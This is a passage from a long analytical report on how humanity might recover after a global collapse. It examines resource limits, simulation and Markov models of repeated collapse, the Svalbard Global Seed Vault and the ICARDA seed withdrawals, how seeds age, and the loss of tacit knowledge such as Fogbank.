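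The 97 per cent is the chance that humanity would last long enough to industrialize again, assuming it would not get permanently stuck before then. The figure is sensitive to the extinction rate. If that rate is as high as one in 14,000 a year, a more cautious limit based on our own species alone, the pessimistic recovery times give a probability of only 32 to 93 per cent.

### Why recovery might fail

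A shortage of accessible fuel is the most concrete reason to doubt that survivors would rebuild. The first industrial societies burned coal that miners could reach with simple tools, and later ones used oil from shallow wells, but much of both is gone. In *What We Owe the Future*, the philosopher MacAskill (2022) makes an exception to the case for recovery if "we've used up all fossil fuels", and cites an essay by Dartnell concluding that industrializing again without them would be difficult.

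Running out of fossil fuels completely seems unlikely. *Climate Change Longtermism* (2023), a report published to accompany the book *What We Owe The Future*, estimates that one to three trillion tonnes of carbon remain in recoverable fossil fuels, and says it is hard to imagine a plausible future in which people burn it all. But one reason it gives is that doing so would take significant improvements in advanced coal extraction. Survivors with picks and steam pumps could not mine coal that today's engineers cannot yet reach, so they would depend on how much is left near the surface.

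Some easily reached coal remains. Rodriguez points to the North Antelope Rochelle mine in the United States, a surface mine that produced about 100 million tons of coal in 2018, twice Britain's output in 1850. However, survivors on another continent could not use this coal without long-distance trade, and every decade of mining leaves less.

Survivors could replace some coal with charcoal, which burns hotter and is renewable, wherever they had enough forest. They could fuel vehicles with alcohol made from crops or wood, or with gas from wood-burning generators, as many Europeans did during the world wars. But growing enough fuel for even one car would take an immense area of land. Wind would help with electricity. A traditional windmill that researchers fitted with a generator produced more than 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year, a little over half the energy that supports one average American.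 An early industrial society could manage on far less energy per person than Americans use, but it would still need intense heat to make steel, brick and cement.

Survivors would also be short of easily mined sulphur, because miners have already taken most of it from accessible volcanic deposits. Sulphur is the main ingredient of sulphuric acid, which is used to make fertilizers, batteries and explosives. Survivors could get sulphur from pyrite, a common mineral, but that would take more chemistry. A short printed procedure for this could be valuable because it would replace an easy method that no longer works.

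The climate might be worse as well. By the time the draft appeared, Rodriguez had come to think permanent stagnation somewhat more likely, mainly because extreme warming could make farming much harder than it was for the first farmers, and temperatures would not return to today's levels for hundreds of thousands of years. MacAskill is less worried about farming. In a passage quoted in *On MacAskill’s What We Owe the Future, Part 1* (2022), he argues that people could adapt, that temperate regions would suffer less than the tropics, and that frozen land further north would become usable. But that passage is about whether warming could cause a collapse, and people who had already lost fertilizer factories, plant breeders and trade would find it harder to adapt. Still, *What We Owe The Future* puts the most likely warming at about 2.7°C, well below the extreme warming that worries Rodriguez.

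The hardest question to resolve is whether industrialization was a fluke. Some economic historians think it needed little more than a growing population with money to spend, in which case the Roman Empire or Song dynasty China might easily have industrialized first. In the 11th century, China had blast furnaces, printing and water-powered textile machinery. Others think abundant natural resources were essential. A third group attributes industrialization to Britain's rare combination of cheap coal, high wages, educated inventors and a culture that rewarded them.

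The historical record cannot settle this, because by the 18th century the world was so connected that an industrial revolution in one country would spread before another country could start its own. We would therefore expect to see only one, whether the necessary conditions were common or rare. If the third group is right, the most important things to preserve may be habits and institutions. Storing the text of a patent law, for example, would not be enough, because the text cannot make people trust the courts.

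Survivors might also have too few children. Rodriguez expects the population to grow at least as fast as it did in early history, partly because people would still understand hygiene. But people in rich countries now choose to have small families, and that preference might outlast the economy that encouraged it. If each woman had four children who lived to adulthood, a population of one billion would double each generation and reach eight billion in three. If each had two, the population would hardly grow, leaving fewer inventors and fewer customers for their inventions.

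After a worldwide collapse, survivors would have no industrialized countries to learn from. China cut the share of its workforce in farming from about 80 to 25 per cent in 50 years, but it could draw on machines and expertise from countries that had already industrialized. Survivors would have that advantage only if some region had kept its industry.

### A simulation of collapse and recovery

Rodriguez's figures are judgements. Blanco and colleagues took a different approach in their 2026 study of Earth's technosphere, the whole of a civilization's technology and its output. Each of their ten 1,000-year futures advances one year at a time:

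1. While a civilization is active, its technology rises by a fixed amount each year and its stock of resources falls by a fixed amount.
2. It collapses if the resources run out. It also collapses if a random number between 0 and 1 falls below a set hazard rate, which represents outside dangers such as war or misaligned AI.
3. On collapse, it keeps only a set fraction of its technology, and its resources drop to zero.
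4. Nothing happens for a set number of years, the recovery delay.
5. It then restarts with a set share of its original resources, the recovery fraction.

They ran each future 200 times, slightly varying most of the inputs. The main result is the share of the 1,000 years in which the civilization is active.

In one simulated future, Living with the Land, civilization begins with 600 units of resources and uses 2.5 a year, so it lasts 240 years. After a 100-year delay it restarts with 10 per cent of the original stock, 60 units, which lasts 24 years. This cycle repeats until the simulation ends, giving six revivals. Together with the first 240 years, they make 384 active years, or 38 per cent of the total, which is also the average across the 200 runs. Doubling the recovery fraction to 20 per cent would raise the active share to 48 per cent, as would halving the delay to 50 years.

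Anyone can reproduce the result by hand, so its value depends on the inputs. Blanco and colleagues chose the recovery settings largely according to how each society is governed. Under rule by a few people, for instance, the delay is 50 to 100 years and the recovery fraction is 10 to 35 per cent. Since these values are assumptions, the simulation provides no evidence that societies recover better under one form of government than another. Two of the futures never collapse because their resource use and hazard rate are both set to zero.

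Some apparent thresholds come from the length of the simulation. In the future that starts with 800 units of resources and uses 1.3 a year, Blanco and colleagues found two collapses when the recovery fraction was between 20 and 50 per cent, but only one when it was 60 per cent. The second collapse is missing at 60 per cent because the second stock of resources lasts about 369 years and the simulation stops before it runs out, not because the civilization has become stable.

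The delays are also short. In the seven futures that always collapse, they range from 40 to 100 years, while Rodriguez's best guess for recovery is 100 to 3,700 years. With a delay of 1,000 years, none of the simulated civilizations would restart before the simulation ended.

None of the runs includes a recovery kit. Blanco and colleagues suggest that kits would raise the recovery fraction, and that explaining their contents better to later generations would shorten the delay. But the fraction restores only resources, so books would more naturally shorten the delay. There are no data on how much time any real collection would save.

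### Why one recovery may not be enough

A society that recovered would regain the ability to destroy itself. Models of repeated collapse account for this by dividing history into states. Survivors may first struggle to stay alive, then form a pre-industrial society, then an industrial one. Next comes a period in which people can make weapons capable of causing another collapse. To escape this period, they must become secure by settling other planets and eventually other star systems. In these models, called Markov chains, each state has a probability of leading to each of the others or to extinction.

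In the simplest version, the odds are the same every time. Let *p* be the chance that a civilization in the dangerous period becomes secure before it next collapses, and *r* the chance that a collapse is followed by recovery. The chance of eventually becoming secure is then *p*/(1 − (1 − *p*)*r*). If, for illustration, *p* is 50 per cent and *r* is 90 per cent, this is 91 per cent before any collapse and 82 per cent just after one. In this example, a collapse lowers the chance of eventually becoming secure by a tenth.

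Prospects are worse if each civilization uses up resources that the next one needs. Keep *p* at 50 per cent, but suppose the chance of recovery is 90 per cent after the first collapse, 60 per cent after the second, 30 per cent after the third and zero after that. The chance of becoming secure is then 80 per cent before any collapse and 61 per cent just after the first. The first recovery is as likely as before, but the collapse lowers the chance of becoming secure by about twice as much, because later civilizations have fewer chances left to recover.

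More detailed versions divide the dangerous period into years of progress, so that smaller setbacks count too. If the risk of collapse in that period were 0.2 per cent a year, a depression that delayed progress by ten years would add roughly two percentage points to the chance of collapsing before reaching safety.

No one has good evidence for these probabilities, and the models barely cover whether a rebuilt society would have better or worse values. The models still help planners distinguish two situations. If time is the limit, because natural disasters or a worsening environment might end humanity first, faster recovery is valuable. If the number of restarts is the limit, leaving coal, metal and phosphorus for later societies may matter more, and a nuclear war that destroyed machinery and buildings would be worse than an equally deadly pandemic that spared them. A very slow recovery could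 have advantages, since after 10,000 years forests would have regrown and much of the excess carbon dioxide would have left the air.

The number of restarts a backup must support affects its design. A store can help people after a second collapse only if the first survivors leave its contents in place or someone restocks it.

### Where a backup would add most

On Rodriguez's main estimate, a perfect backup could prevent a permanent failure to recover in at most three out of 100 collapses, and perhaps in only one out of 10,000. The more cautious extinction rate raises that maximum to 68 out of 100 at the pessimistic end, but a backup would reach it only by removing every obstacle to recovery, including missing fuel and a bad climate. The case for most backups therefore depends at least as much on shortening the recovery as on preventing permanent failure.

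A backup could still save a lot of time. If recovery would take 1,000 years with the help of surviving libraries, it would take 1,100 to 2,000 years without them, by Rodriguez's multiplier for books. A backup that fully replaced the libraries could therefore save 100 to 1,000 years, but only if nearly all of them were gone. It would save almost no time if thousands remained within reach.

A durable archive is more useful when recovery is slow. Within the first century, survivors could read ordinary books and salvage working parts from old machines. If recovery took 3,700 years, the upper end of Rodriguez's best guess, most paper would have rotted long before anyone was ready to use the instructions on it to build a power station. Clay or metal records might then be the only copies left.

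Living material can be scarce from the start. If people stopped farming for even a few decades, they could lose many crops for good. Rodriguez, whose account is hopeful, acknowledges that survivors who lost farming completely would have to find seeds in an existing seed vault. Even this estimate of how well people would do on their own therefore relies partly on a backup.

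## Storing seeds and other living material

The largest backup of crop seed is the Svalbard Global Seed Vault, which newspapers often call the doomsday vault. Norway built it inside a mountain on Spitsbergen, an Arctic island about halfway between the Norwegian mainland and the North Pole. According to the operators' *Purpose, operations and organisation*, the vault might have a role after a global catastrophe, but most of its value lies in replacing collections that individual genebanks lose to war, natural disaster or mismanagement. Most of its rules follow from that purpose, and some would be awkward after a collapse.

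### How the vault works

Only genebanks and similar institutions may deposit seeds in the Svalbard Global Seed Vault, and the vault's *Depositors* lists three conditions. The institution must keep the same material in its own long-term collection and be able to grow new seed from it. It must already have a copy in another genebank, so the one in Svalbard is a second backup. It must also offer seed from its own stocks for breeding, research and education. Storage is free, but depositors pay the freight. Norwegian and European law keeps out genetically modified seeds, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* from NordGen, the Nordic countries' joint genebank, which handles the seeds at the vault.

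Depositors still own the seeds they send. Staff do not open the sealed boxes, and only the institution that sent a box can ask for it back. This reassures countries that don't want others using their crops without permission, but if a genebank and its government had both disappeared, nobody would have the right to withdraw its seeds. Survivors who reached the vault would presumably ignore this rule, but they would have more trouble finding out what was in the boxes, because the full list is in an online database. To address this, NordGen has begun printing each box's data on strips of film and attaching them to the boxes. It labelled 470 boxes this way in 2025, according to its *Svalbard Global Seed Vault*.

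The entrance to the seed vault on Svalbard is 130 metres above sea level. *The Svalbard Global Seed Vault*, an article in the journal *Genetic Resources*, describes an 80-metre tunnel leading to a hall and three chambers under 40 to 60 metres of rock. The permafrost there is between −3 and −5°C, and machines powered by the local power plant cool the chambers to −18°C, the recommended temperature for long-term seed storage. A sample should contain at least 500 living seeds, or 300 if the plants are genetically uniform. Depositors dry the seeds and seal them in aluminium pouches. Nobody works at the vault permanently. NordGen opens it three times a year for deposits, and Statsbygg, the agency that looks after Norway's public buildings, monitors it in between.

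Norway spent about €8.3 million building the vault and later about €20 million upgrading it. Running it costs about €1 million a year, most of it from the Norwegian agriculture ministry and the Crop Trust, an international organization that finances genebanks. That is roughly 70 cents per sample per year, not counting what depositors spend on growing, testing and replacing the seeds.

The Svalbard vault held 1,401,285 samples in June 2026, according to the Norwegian Ministry of Agriculture and Food's *Svalbard Global Seed Vault Crosses Major Milestone* (2026). In October, 21 genebanks added more than 16,000, according to Xinhua's *Ukraine deposits seeds in Norway's Arctic vault for 1st time since 2022* (2026). The total is now about 1.42 million, and the vault has room for 4.5 million. Wheat, rice and barley made up more than two fifths of the samples at the end of 2024. *Genebanks at Risk*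 (2023) counts nearly 7.4 million accessions (distinct seed samples, each with its own record) in about 1,750 genebanks and collections worldwide, though many duplicate one another.

### The withdrawals after the war in Syria

By early 2025, only one depositor had needed its seeds back. The International Center for Agricultural Research in the Dry Areas, or ICARDA, kept its genebank at Tel Hadya, near Aleppo. The collection was especially rich in wheat, barley, lentils and chickpeas from the Fertile Crescent, where people first domesticated many of these crops. ICARDA began sending copies to Svalbard in 2008 and went on sending them after war broke out in 2011. By its last shipment in 2014 it had deposited 116,476 accessions, about 80 per cent of the collection it held in Syria. The next year, unable to run the genebank any longer, it decided to rebuild in Lebanon and Morocco. Figures from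 ICARDA show that it took everything back in three batches:

| Year | Accessions sent to Lebanon | Accessions sent to Morocco | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 8,781 | 29,290 | 38,071 |
| 2017 | 19,891 | 34,465 | 54,356 |
| 2019 | 7,615 | 16,434 | 24,049 |
| All years | 36,287 | 80,189 | 116,476 |

Staff sowed the first batch in November 2015 and harvested new seed in 2016. In 2017 they returned fresh seed of more than 20,000 accessions to the vault, according to Svalbard Global Seed Vault's *ICARDA seeds safe back in Lebanon and Morocco*. The vault's coordinator, Åsmund Asdal, said in Crop Trust's *An international rescue mission from Syria to Svalbard* that no samples were lost and all germinated well. This is good evidence that the packing, records and legal arrangements work, but weak evidence that seeds survive very long storage, because none had been in the vault for more than 11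 years.

Shipping the seeds cost relatively little. *More than 50000 seeds withdrawn from seed vault* puts Crop Trust's contributions to the shipments at just over $75,000 by 2017. Growing the seeds took much longer, because the packets were too small to share with breeders and ICARDA had to multiply each accession while keeping it separate from the others. Some crops had to grow in cages that kept out stray pollen, and some of the cages needed their own bumblebees. Crop Trust's *Safeguarding Ethiopian Wheat and Other Centuries-old Landraces in Svalbard* reported in June 2023 that 113,379 of ICARDA's 152,305 samples had a copy in the vault. The share was over 95 per cent for barley and 90 per cent for wheat, but lower for crops that are harder to grow. Thanos Tsivelikas, ICARDA's genebank manager in Morocco, expected that regrowing the rest of the withdrawn seeds would take about two more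 years.

The original collection at Tel Hadya in Syria was lost, but fewer than 2,000 samples have no replacement, according to a Syrian state news report republished by Italy's trade agency (ITA, 2026). Svalbard's backups are only part of the reason, since about a fifth of the collection had never been stored there. Other genebanks also held copies, and during the war ICARDA sent Turkey nearly 14,000 samples that had no duplicate anywhere.

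The withdrawals came close to a restore test, in which people recover what they stored using only the backup. But ICARDA also had experienced staff, foreign donors, regular flights and two host countries at peace, and it still needed about ten years. After a worldwide collapse, survivors would have to do the same work without most of that help, though they could start with far fewer varieties.

### The water in the tunnel

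In October 2016, heavy rain and unusual warmth sent water into the Svalbard vault's entrance tunnel. A Statsbygg spokeswoman told Sierra Club's *Is the Svalbard Global Seed Vault Truly Impregnable?* that the water ran in about 20 metres and froze, and that workers spent a few days removing the ice by hand. Reuters reported that the water stayed within the 15-metre entrance hall. By either account, it stopped far short of the seeds, which were more than 110 metres inside.

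Smaller leaks had occurred every melting season, and Statsbygg had already installed pumps. The designers had expected the permafrost to re-form around the tunnel after construction, but Statsbygg acknowledged that this had not happened as planned, according to High North News' *Seed vault not endangered*. In 2017 workers removed heat sources from the tunnel, built waterproof walls inside it and dug drainage ditches on the mountainside, according to Svalbard Global Seed Vault's *Towards a watertight access tunnel*. By 2019 Norway had replaced the tunnel with a watertight concrete one and put new cooling machines in a separate building.

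Headlines about a flooded vault were misleading, because the seeds were never in danger. But a building meant to need little attention needed a major repair within ten years, and the upgrade cost more than twice as much as the original construction. Norway could pay for it and had engineers available. The designers of a store that might go unattended for a century should assume that water will get in and that nobody will pump it out.

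### Genebanks lost and rescued elsewhere

ICARDA was lucky that most of its deposits reached Svalbard before the war. Other genebanks have fared worse. Looters destroyed Iraq's seed collection after the invasion of 2003, according to Syria Direct's *Seeds against bombs* (2025). In 2011 a flood at Thailand's national genebank destroyed some of its 20,000 unique rice accessions.

Ukraine's seed collection is still far from safe. The national genebank holds more than 154,300 samples, nearly 57,000 of them of Ukrainian origin, according to AgroPortal's *Ukraine to Transfer 1,000 Seed Samples to the World's Seed Vault* (2026). In October 2026 it sent 773 samples to Svalbard, its first deposit since the full-scale Russian invasion began in 2022. That was about 0.5% of the collection, and the genebank had planned to send at least 1,000 samples. Sudan also sent seeds to the vault in early 2025, during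 its civil war, and another 982 samples in June 2026, including 444 of pearl millet and 238 of sorghum. The June samples fitted in one box, which gives some idea of how little space is needed to protect a country's staple crops.

Farmers saved seeds in Syria too, without a vault. Some carried them across front lines or abroad as refugees, and women smuggled them into besieged districts in bags of spices. A network of farming cooperatives in Europe grew Syrian varieties obtained from refugees and national seed banks, and sent seed back to the region. One farm in Lebanon built a library of more than 1,000 seed types from several countries. Ibrahim al-Youssef, a farmer who had worked there, went home to his village near Aleppo after the government fell in December 2024 and began growing local vegetables and giving away the seed. The network saved far fewer varieties than ICARDA did, but people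 who knew how to grow its seeds already had them, which would be a considerable advantage after a collapse.

### How seeds age

A seed can be stored in a cold vault only if it tolerates drying. Botanists call such seeds "orthodox". They include wheat, rice, maize and beans, and they generally live longer the drier and colder they are, within limits. "Recalcitrant" seeds, such as those of cocoa, mango and coconut, die when they dry out, and if they are frozen while moist, ice crystals rupture their cells.

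Even a dry, frozen seed slowly deteriorates. In 1980 the seed scientists Richard Ellis and Eric Roberts published an equation for predicting how quickly a batch of orthodox seeds will die:

v = Kᵢ − p/σ

Here *v* is the share of seeds still alive after *p* days and *Kᵢ* is the share alive at the start. Both are in probits, a scale that counts standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50 per cent is 0, 85 per cent is 1.04 and 98 per cent is 2.05. The equation assumes that the lifespans of seeds in a batch follow a bell curve, and σ is the spread of that curve, which is also the number of days the batch takes to fall by one probit. It depends on the seeds' moisture content *m*, as a percentage of their weight, and the temperature *t* in degrees Celsius:

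log₁₀ σ = K_E − C_W log₁₀ m − C_H t − C_Q t²

The four constants have to be measured for each species. For barley, Ellis and Roberts found 9.983, 5.896, 0.040 and 0.000428. With 7 per cent moisture at −18°C, the right-hand side is 9.983 − 4.983 + 0.720 − 0.139, or 5.581. So σ is about 380,000 days, or 1,040 years. A batch that starts with 98 per cent of its seeds alive has to fall by 1.02 probits to reach 85 per cent, a common threshold for growing new seed, which would take about 1,060 years. The same calculation for other conditions gives very different results:

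| Barley moisture | Temperature | Roughly comparable to | Time to fall from 98 to 85 per cent alive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 per cent | 20°C | Grain in a warm shed | 15 months |
| 7 per cent | 20°C | Dried, sealed seed at room temperature | 30 years |
| 7 per cent | −4°C | Svalbard with the cooling off | 400 years |
| 7 per cent | −18°C | Svalbard today | 1,060 years |

Without a freezer or any electricity, drying seeds and sealing them in a jar makes them last about 24 times as long (second row). The third row supports the vault's claim that permafrost would protect the seeds if the power failed, at least for barley and as long as the rock stays that cold. Storage life also depends heavily on the seeds' initial quality. If only 90 per cent of them were alive at the start, the batch would reach the threshold after about 260 years at −18°C instead of 1,060.

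The long survival times are extrapolations, because Ellis and Roberts worked out the constants from seeds that aged quickly enough to observe. A 100-year germination experiment in the vault, which NordGen finished setting up in 2025, should eventually give better evidence. Seeds of other crops will not last as long as barley, and those of onion and lettuce, for example, are known to be short-lived.

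Genebanks regrow seeds long before the whole batch is dead because a traditional variety is a mixture of slightly different plants, and those whose seeds store badly disappear first. A grower who waits until only a tenth of the seeds are alive may get back a different, less diverse variety. Depositors test seeds from the same batch at home and send replacements to the Svalbard vault when germination falls too low. This would stop after a collapse. The vault would still be useful to survivors and their grandchildren, and probably for several centuries for crops with long-lived seeds, but it could not help people living 10,000 years from now.

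### From one packet to a harvest

A packet of 500 wheat seeds weighs about 20 grams. If each seed produced 50 at harvest and growers resowed the whole harvest each season, they would have 1 kilogram after the first season, then 50 kilograms, 2.5 tonnes, 125 tonnes, and 6,250 tonnes after the fifth. At about 250 kilograms of grain per person, that would feed 25,000 people for a year.

A fifty-fold increase is reasonable on a modern farm, where 100 kilograms of seed might produce five tonnes of wheat on a hectare. In the first season or two, people tending a small plot by hand could do better, because well-spaced wheat plants can each produce more than 100 grains. But the fifth sowing would cover 1,250 hectares, which would take ploughs, draught animals or fuel, and a lot of labour. Without fertilizer, the increase could easily be only ten-fold, and medieval European farmers often got only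 four or five grains for each one they sowed.

| Increase per season | Wheat after five seasons | Seasons needed to reach 6,250 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| 50-fold | 6,250 tonnes | 5 |
| 20-fold | 64 tonnes | 7 |
| 10-fold | 2 tonnes | 9 |
| 5-fold | 63 kilograms | 13 |

All of these figures assume that every seed is alive, no harvest fails and nobody eats any of the grain. Hungry people might eat some of it, and prudent growers would hold back part of each harvest in case the next one failed. Both would slow the build-up of seed. Syria's current programme to restore its seed supply is more cautious than the fifty-fold calculation. According to ITA, a research station there plans to increase its stock of each approved wheat and barley variety from 10 kilograms to about 50, then multiply it further and get certified seed to farmers within five years.

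A seed vault therefore cannot replace a food reserve. The original packet of wheat would make about one slice of bread. If all 1.42 million samples in Svalbard weighed as much as that packet, the vault would hold 28 tonnes, enough to feed around 110 people for a year. Survivors would need other food for at least five years before wheat grown from one packet could make much difference to a town.

They would probably start with ordinary wheat from a barn or silo, since it is seed and most of it will grow if it is fairly fresh and dry. A farmer who had saved one 50-kilogram sack would be two seasons ahead of anyone with a packet from Svalbard. The vault's samples would matter most where a crop had vanished from the region, or where the surviving variety could not cope with a new disease or a colder climate. Even then, someone would have to choose among more than 268,000 samples of wheat and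 its close relatives, many of them wild plants or breeding material that no farmer would want to grow for food. A planner who wants to help people restart farming should store kilograms of a few reliable varieties that grow without fertilizer and breed true, close to where people will plant them.

### What seed vaults leave out

Many important foods don't come from storable seed. Farmers grow potatoes, cassava, sweet potatoes and bananas from tubers, cuttings or shoots, so each plant is a copy of its parent. Cultivated bananas rarely produce seeds, and potatoes grown from seed differ from their parent and from one another. To preserve a particular variety, a genebank has to grow it in a field, keep tiny plants in tubes on nutrient jelly, or freeze its growing tips. Plants in a field are exposed to disease and war, and plants in tubes need fresh jelly every few months or years. Survivors could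 keep a potato variety going without a laboratory, but they would have to replant it every year.

Livestock are harder to store. Breeders can freeze semen or embryos, but they need a living female to carry the young. Frozen stocks could therefore restore a lost breed of cattle if some cows had survived, but not the whole species if none had. Small herds in many places are a better backup for the species, and they produce milk in the meantime.

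Microbes are easy to overlook when storing living material. Beans and clover rely on bacteria in their roots to take nitrogen from the air, and may grow poorly in soil that lacks the right strain. Brewers, cheesemakers and drug companies also depend on particular yeasts, bacteria and moulds. Many of these microbes survive freeze-drying, which removes the water from a frozen sample under vacuum. Dried bacteria sealed in a glass tube can last for decades in a cool place, and a large collection fits in a cupboard.

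Seed collections have their largest gaps in wild species. Breeders use the wild relatives of crops as a source of resistance to disease and drought. *Review of Crop Wild Relative Conservation and Use* cites an analysis of 1,076 wild relatives of 81 crops. Genebanks held too few samples of 95 per cent of them, and no seeds of about a third. Svalbard takes only plants that matter for food and farming, so other wild plants need separate collections, such as the Millennium Seed Bank in England.

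### Cells in liquid nitrogen

Most animal cells cannot survive drying or an ordinary freezer, so laboratories keep them in liquid nitrogen, which boils at −196°C. Technicians add a chemical that limits ice damage, cool the cells slowly and put them in an insulated tank. At that temperature chemical reactions almost stop, and the cells can stay usable for decades. In 2020 a domestic horse gave birth to a clone of a Przewalski's horse, a rare wild species, made from cells that had been frozen for 40 years.

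The birth also took a lot of equipment and skill. Scientists had to put the frozen cell's nucleus into an egg, grow an embryo and implant it in a closely related animal. Survivors of a collapse could do none of this until they had rebuilt advanced biology. By then the cells would almost certainly be dead, because liquid nitrogen boils away even in a good tank, and making more takes an industrial plant and plenty of electricity. For example, a tank that held 300 litres and lost 3 a day would be dry after 100 days.

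Cryogenic storage tanks fail even in rich cities with working infrastructure. In March 2018, a tank at a fertility clinic in Cleveland warmed up over a weekend while its remote alarm was off, and the clinic lost more than 4,000 frozen eggs and embryos.

Colossal Biosciences, an American company that tries to recreate extinct animals, has announced a BioVault in Dubai for frozen cells and tissue from threatened species. It could be valuable for conservation while industry is running, since a species that dies out in the wild might still have cells in storage. It would be a much weaker backup for civilization than a seed vault, because if supplies stopped, the tanks in Dubai would warm to desert temperatures, while Svalbard's chambers would warm only to a few degrees below zero. Some proposals would store living cells on the Moon to keep them cold without supplies.

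### Choosing what to store first

A planner with limited space should prioritize living material that is hard to recreate, that survivors would need early, and that isn't stored anywhere else they could reach. An item that clearly fails one of these criteria should rank lower, however well it meets the other two.

| Material | Hard to recreate? | Needed early? | Stored nowhere else? | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
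| Local millet or bean variety in a single genebank | Yes, after centuries of selection by farmers | Yes | Yes | Very high |
| Cassava or potato variety in a single field collection | Yes | Yes | Yes | Very high, but as living plants |
| Root bacteria for beans | Fairly | Yes, where the soil lacks them | Seldom | Medium, and very cheap |
| Common bread wheat | Yes | Yes | No, many farms have it | Low for a vault; useful as local sacks |
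| High-yielding penicillin mould | Yes, after years of selection | Later, once people can run fermenters | No, several collections have it | Medium |
| Baker's yeast | No, wild yeast also raises dough | Yes | No | Low |
| Frozen rhinoceros cells | Yes | No | Often | Low for recovery |

As the last row shows, the rule ranks things by their use in rebuilding. People may have good reasons unrelated to recovery for saving a rhinoceros, and they should pay for that from a conservation budget.

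For Ukraine, the rule would put food crops with no copy abroad first, then samples of Ukrainian origin, then the rest of the national collection. If two items still seem equally important, the better choice is the one that would survive longer without care. That usually means choosing dry seeds over plants in tubes, and plants in tubes over anything in liquid nitrogen.

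## Which knowledge would help people rebuild

Most written knowledge is useful only to people who already have many other resources, unlike a packet of beans, which anyone with soil and a digging stick can use. Hanson (2007) objects to storing modern libraries for this reason in *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*. The value of almost any tool or skill depends on what else is nearby. A nuclear engineer's skills may be worth millions in a rich country and nothing in a poor one. If only 100 people were left, Hanson argues, their machines would soon break down and their books would have little practical use. He compares storing a modern library to sending poor countries unsuitable medicines, books and computers, as charities sometimes do.

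### How many people it takes to use a book

Hanson chose 100 people because groups of about 70 seem to have settled both Polynesia and the Americas. The survivors would have to hunt and gather until there were enough of them to farm, then farm until they were numerous and dense enough for industry. Hanson expects this to take up to 20,000 years. He would place practising hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers in a refuge, along with the tools they find useful. They might take turns in the refuge to keep their skills fresh.

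The estimate of 20,000 years is based on the assumption that the survivors' descendants would multiply as slowly as early farmers did, doubling every thousand years. Twenty doublings would turn 100 people into about 105 million. But Hanson attributes much of that slowness to the time people took to domesticate new plants and animals, which survivors with modern wheat and goats would not have to repeat. If they grew by one per cent a year, 100 people would become 10,000 in about 460 years and a million in about 930. Hanson's objection is therefore much stronger for the first few generations than for the thousands of years after them.

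In *The Knowledge* (2014), Dartnell instead hopes that survivors could take shortcuts. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Dartnell describes looking for the things one would most want to tell someone 2,000 years ago, because they are simple to explain but were discovered late. One example is the wheelbarrow, which combines a wheel with a lever but reached Europe only in the Middle Ages, thousands of years after the wheel. Dartnell's first choice is germ theory, together with instructions for building the microscope that would confirm it. The Romans had glass and could have built one if they had known how.

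There is good evidence that this fact is valuable. In 1847 Ignaz Semmelweis made doctors at a Vienna maternity clinic wash their hands in a chlorine solution, and deaths among the mothers fell from about 18 per cent in April to about 2 per cent in June. Most doctors still rejected the idea. A microscope alone was not enough to settle the matter either. Antonie van Leeuwenhoek saw bacteria in the 1670s, but nobody proved that they caused disease for another two centuries. A backup should therefore give readers the rule, the reason for it and a demonstration they can repeat.

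A recovering society could not take every technological shortcut. Dartnell doubts that it could go straight to solar panels, because they need silicon almost as pure as that in computer chips, and purifying it would already take plenty of energy. It could more easily make mirrors and use them to focus sunlight and boil water for a steam engine. It could also fit a medieval-style windmill with a generator, which would take only magnets, copper wire and an understanding of how they work together.

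Hanson and Dartnell disagree less than they seem to, because they have societies of different sizes in mind. Dartnell says that 10 or 100 people are not a society, which takes thousands or tens of thousands. Suppose that half of all people can work and that nine out of ten workers have to produce food:

| People in regular contact | Full-time workers outside farming | Knowledge they could probably use |
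|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | Safe water, sanitation, childbirth, saving seed |
| 10,000 | 500 | Soap, lime, glass, charcoal iron, windmills, printing |
| 1 million | 50,000 | Steel, engines, generators, basic industrial chemistry |

The last column is a rough judgement, but it shows why one glassmaker among 100 people would be a luxury. Even Rodriguez's worst case leaves 800,000 survivors, far more than Hanson's 100. But if they lived in isolated groups of a few hundred, each group would be much closer to the first row than the third. Instructions for building boats and keeping roads open might then be more useful than instructions for making steel, because they would put more people in contact.

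### Skills that do not survive on paper

A society with enough people and the right books can still fail to rebuild because nobody has the necessary skills. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, argue that if bomb designers died without training successors, later designers would have to repeat something like the original invention.

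Their newspaper summary, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, recounts how the physicist Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join the new laboratory at Los Alamos because designing the bomb would be too easy. The design took several thousand staff. In June 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist there, gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of it. With Stalin's full support, Soviet scientists took four years to copy the bomb, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain also took longer than the original project, even though several British scientists had worked on the American bomb.

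These comparisons overstate the role of skill. The Soviet Union had to produce plutonium in a country devastated by war, and even with perfect instructions it would still have had to build the reactors. MacKenzie and Spinardi also accept that people willing to take short cuts might put together a crude device reasonably quickly. This matters for backups because a rough design that still works when built slightly wrong needs less tacit knowledge than a refined one, so a backup should usually contain the rough one.

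The United States later had trouble remaking Fogbank, a secret material in some of its nuclear warheads. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the warheads, needed more of it to refurbish a type called the W76. According to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the US government's audit office (GAO), the agency had kept few records of how it made Fogbank in the 1980s. Almost all the experts had retired or left, and only a small pilot plant remained. The agency built a new factory, but in March 2007 it found problems with the final batches.

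Historic Mysteries attributes the trouble with remaking Fogbank to modern cleaning methods, which removed an impurity the material needed. The original makers apparently did not know that the impurity mattered. If so, even excellent records of what they thought they were doing would have left it out. Samples of the old ingredients and the finished product would have helped to supplement the records, because later workers could have compared them with their own.

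Lost skill was only one cause of the trouble, which cost $69 million and caused a year's delay. Solving the production problems took $22 million of that, and the rest paid for developing an alternative material and keeping an assembly plant ready. GAO also blames poor management, since the new factory opened about a year late and NNSA did not make full use of the pilot plant. In a reply that appears in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), NNSA denied that it had forgotten the recipe but agreed that retirements had made the task harder. It eventually succeeded, but it had laboratories, money and a pilot plant, which survivors would not have.

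Better records would still have helped. A skilled worker may never have recorded where the clay came from or what colour the furnace should be, because everyone in the workshop knew. An interviewer with a camera could now capture much of this. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026) cites production records from the closed Rocky Flats weapons plant as an example of how old data can help with new work.

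### Whether small groups lose skills

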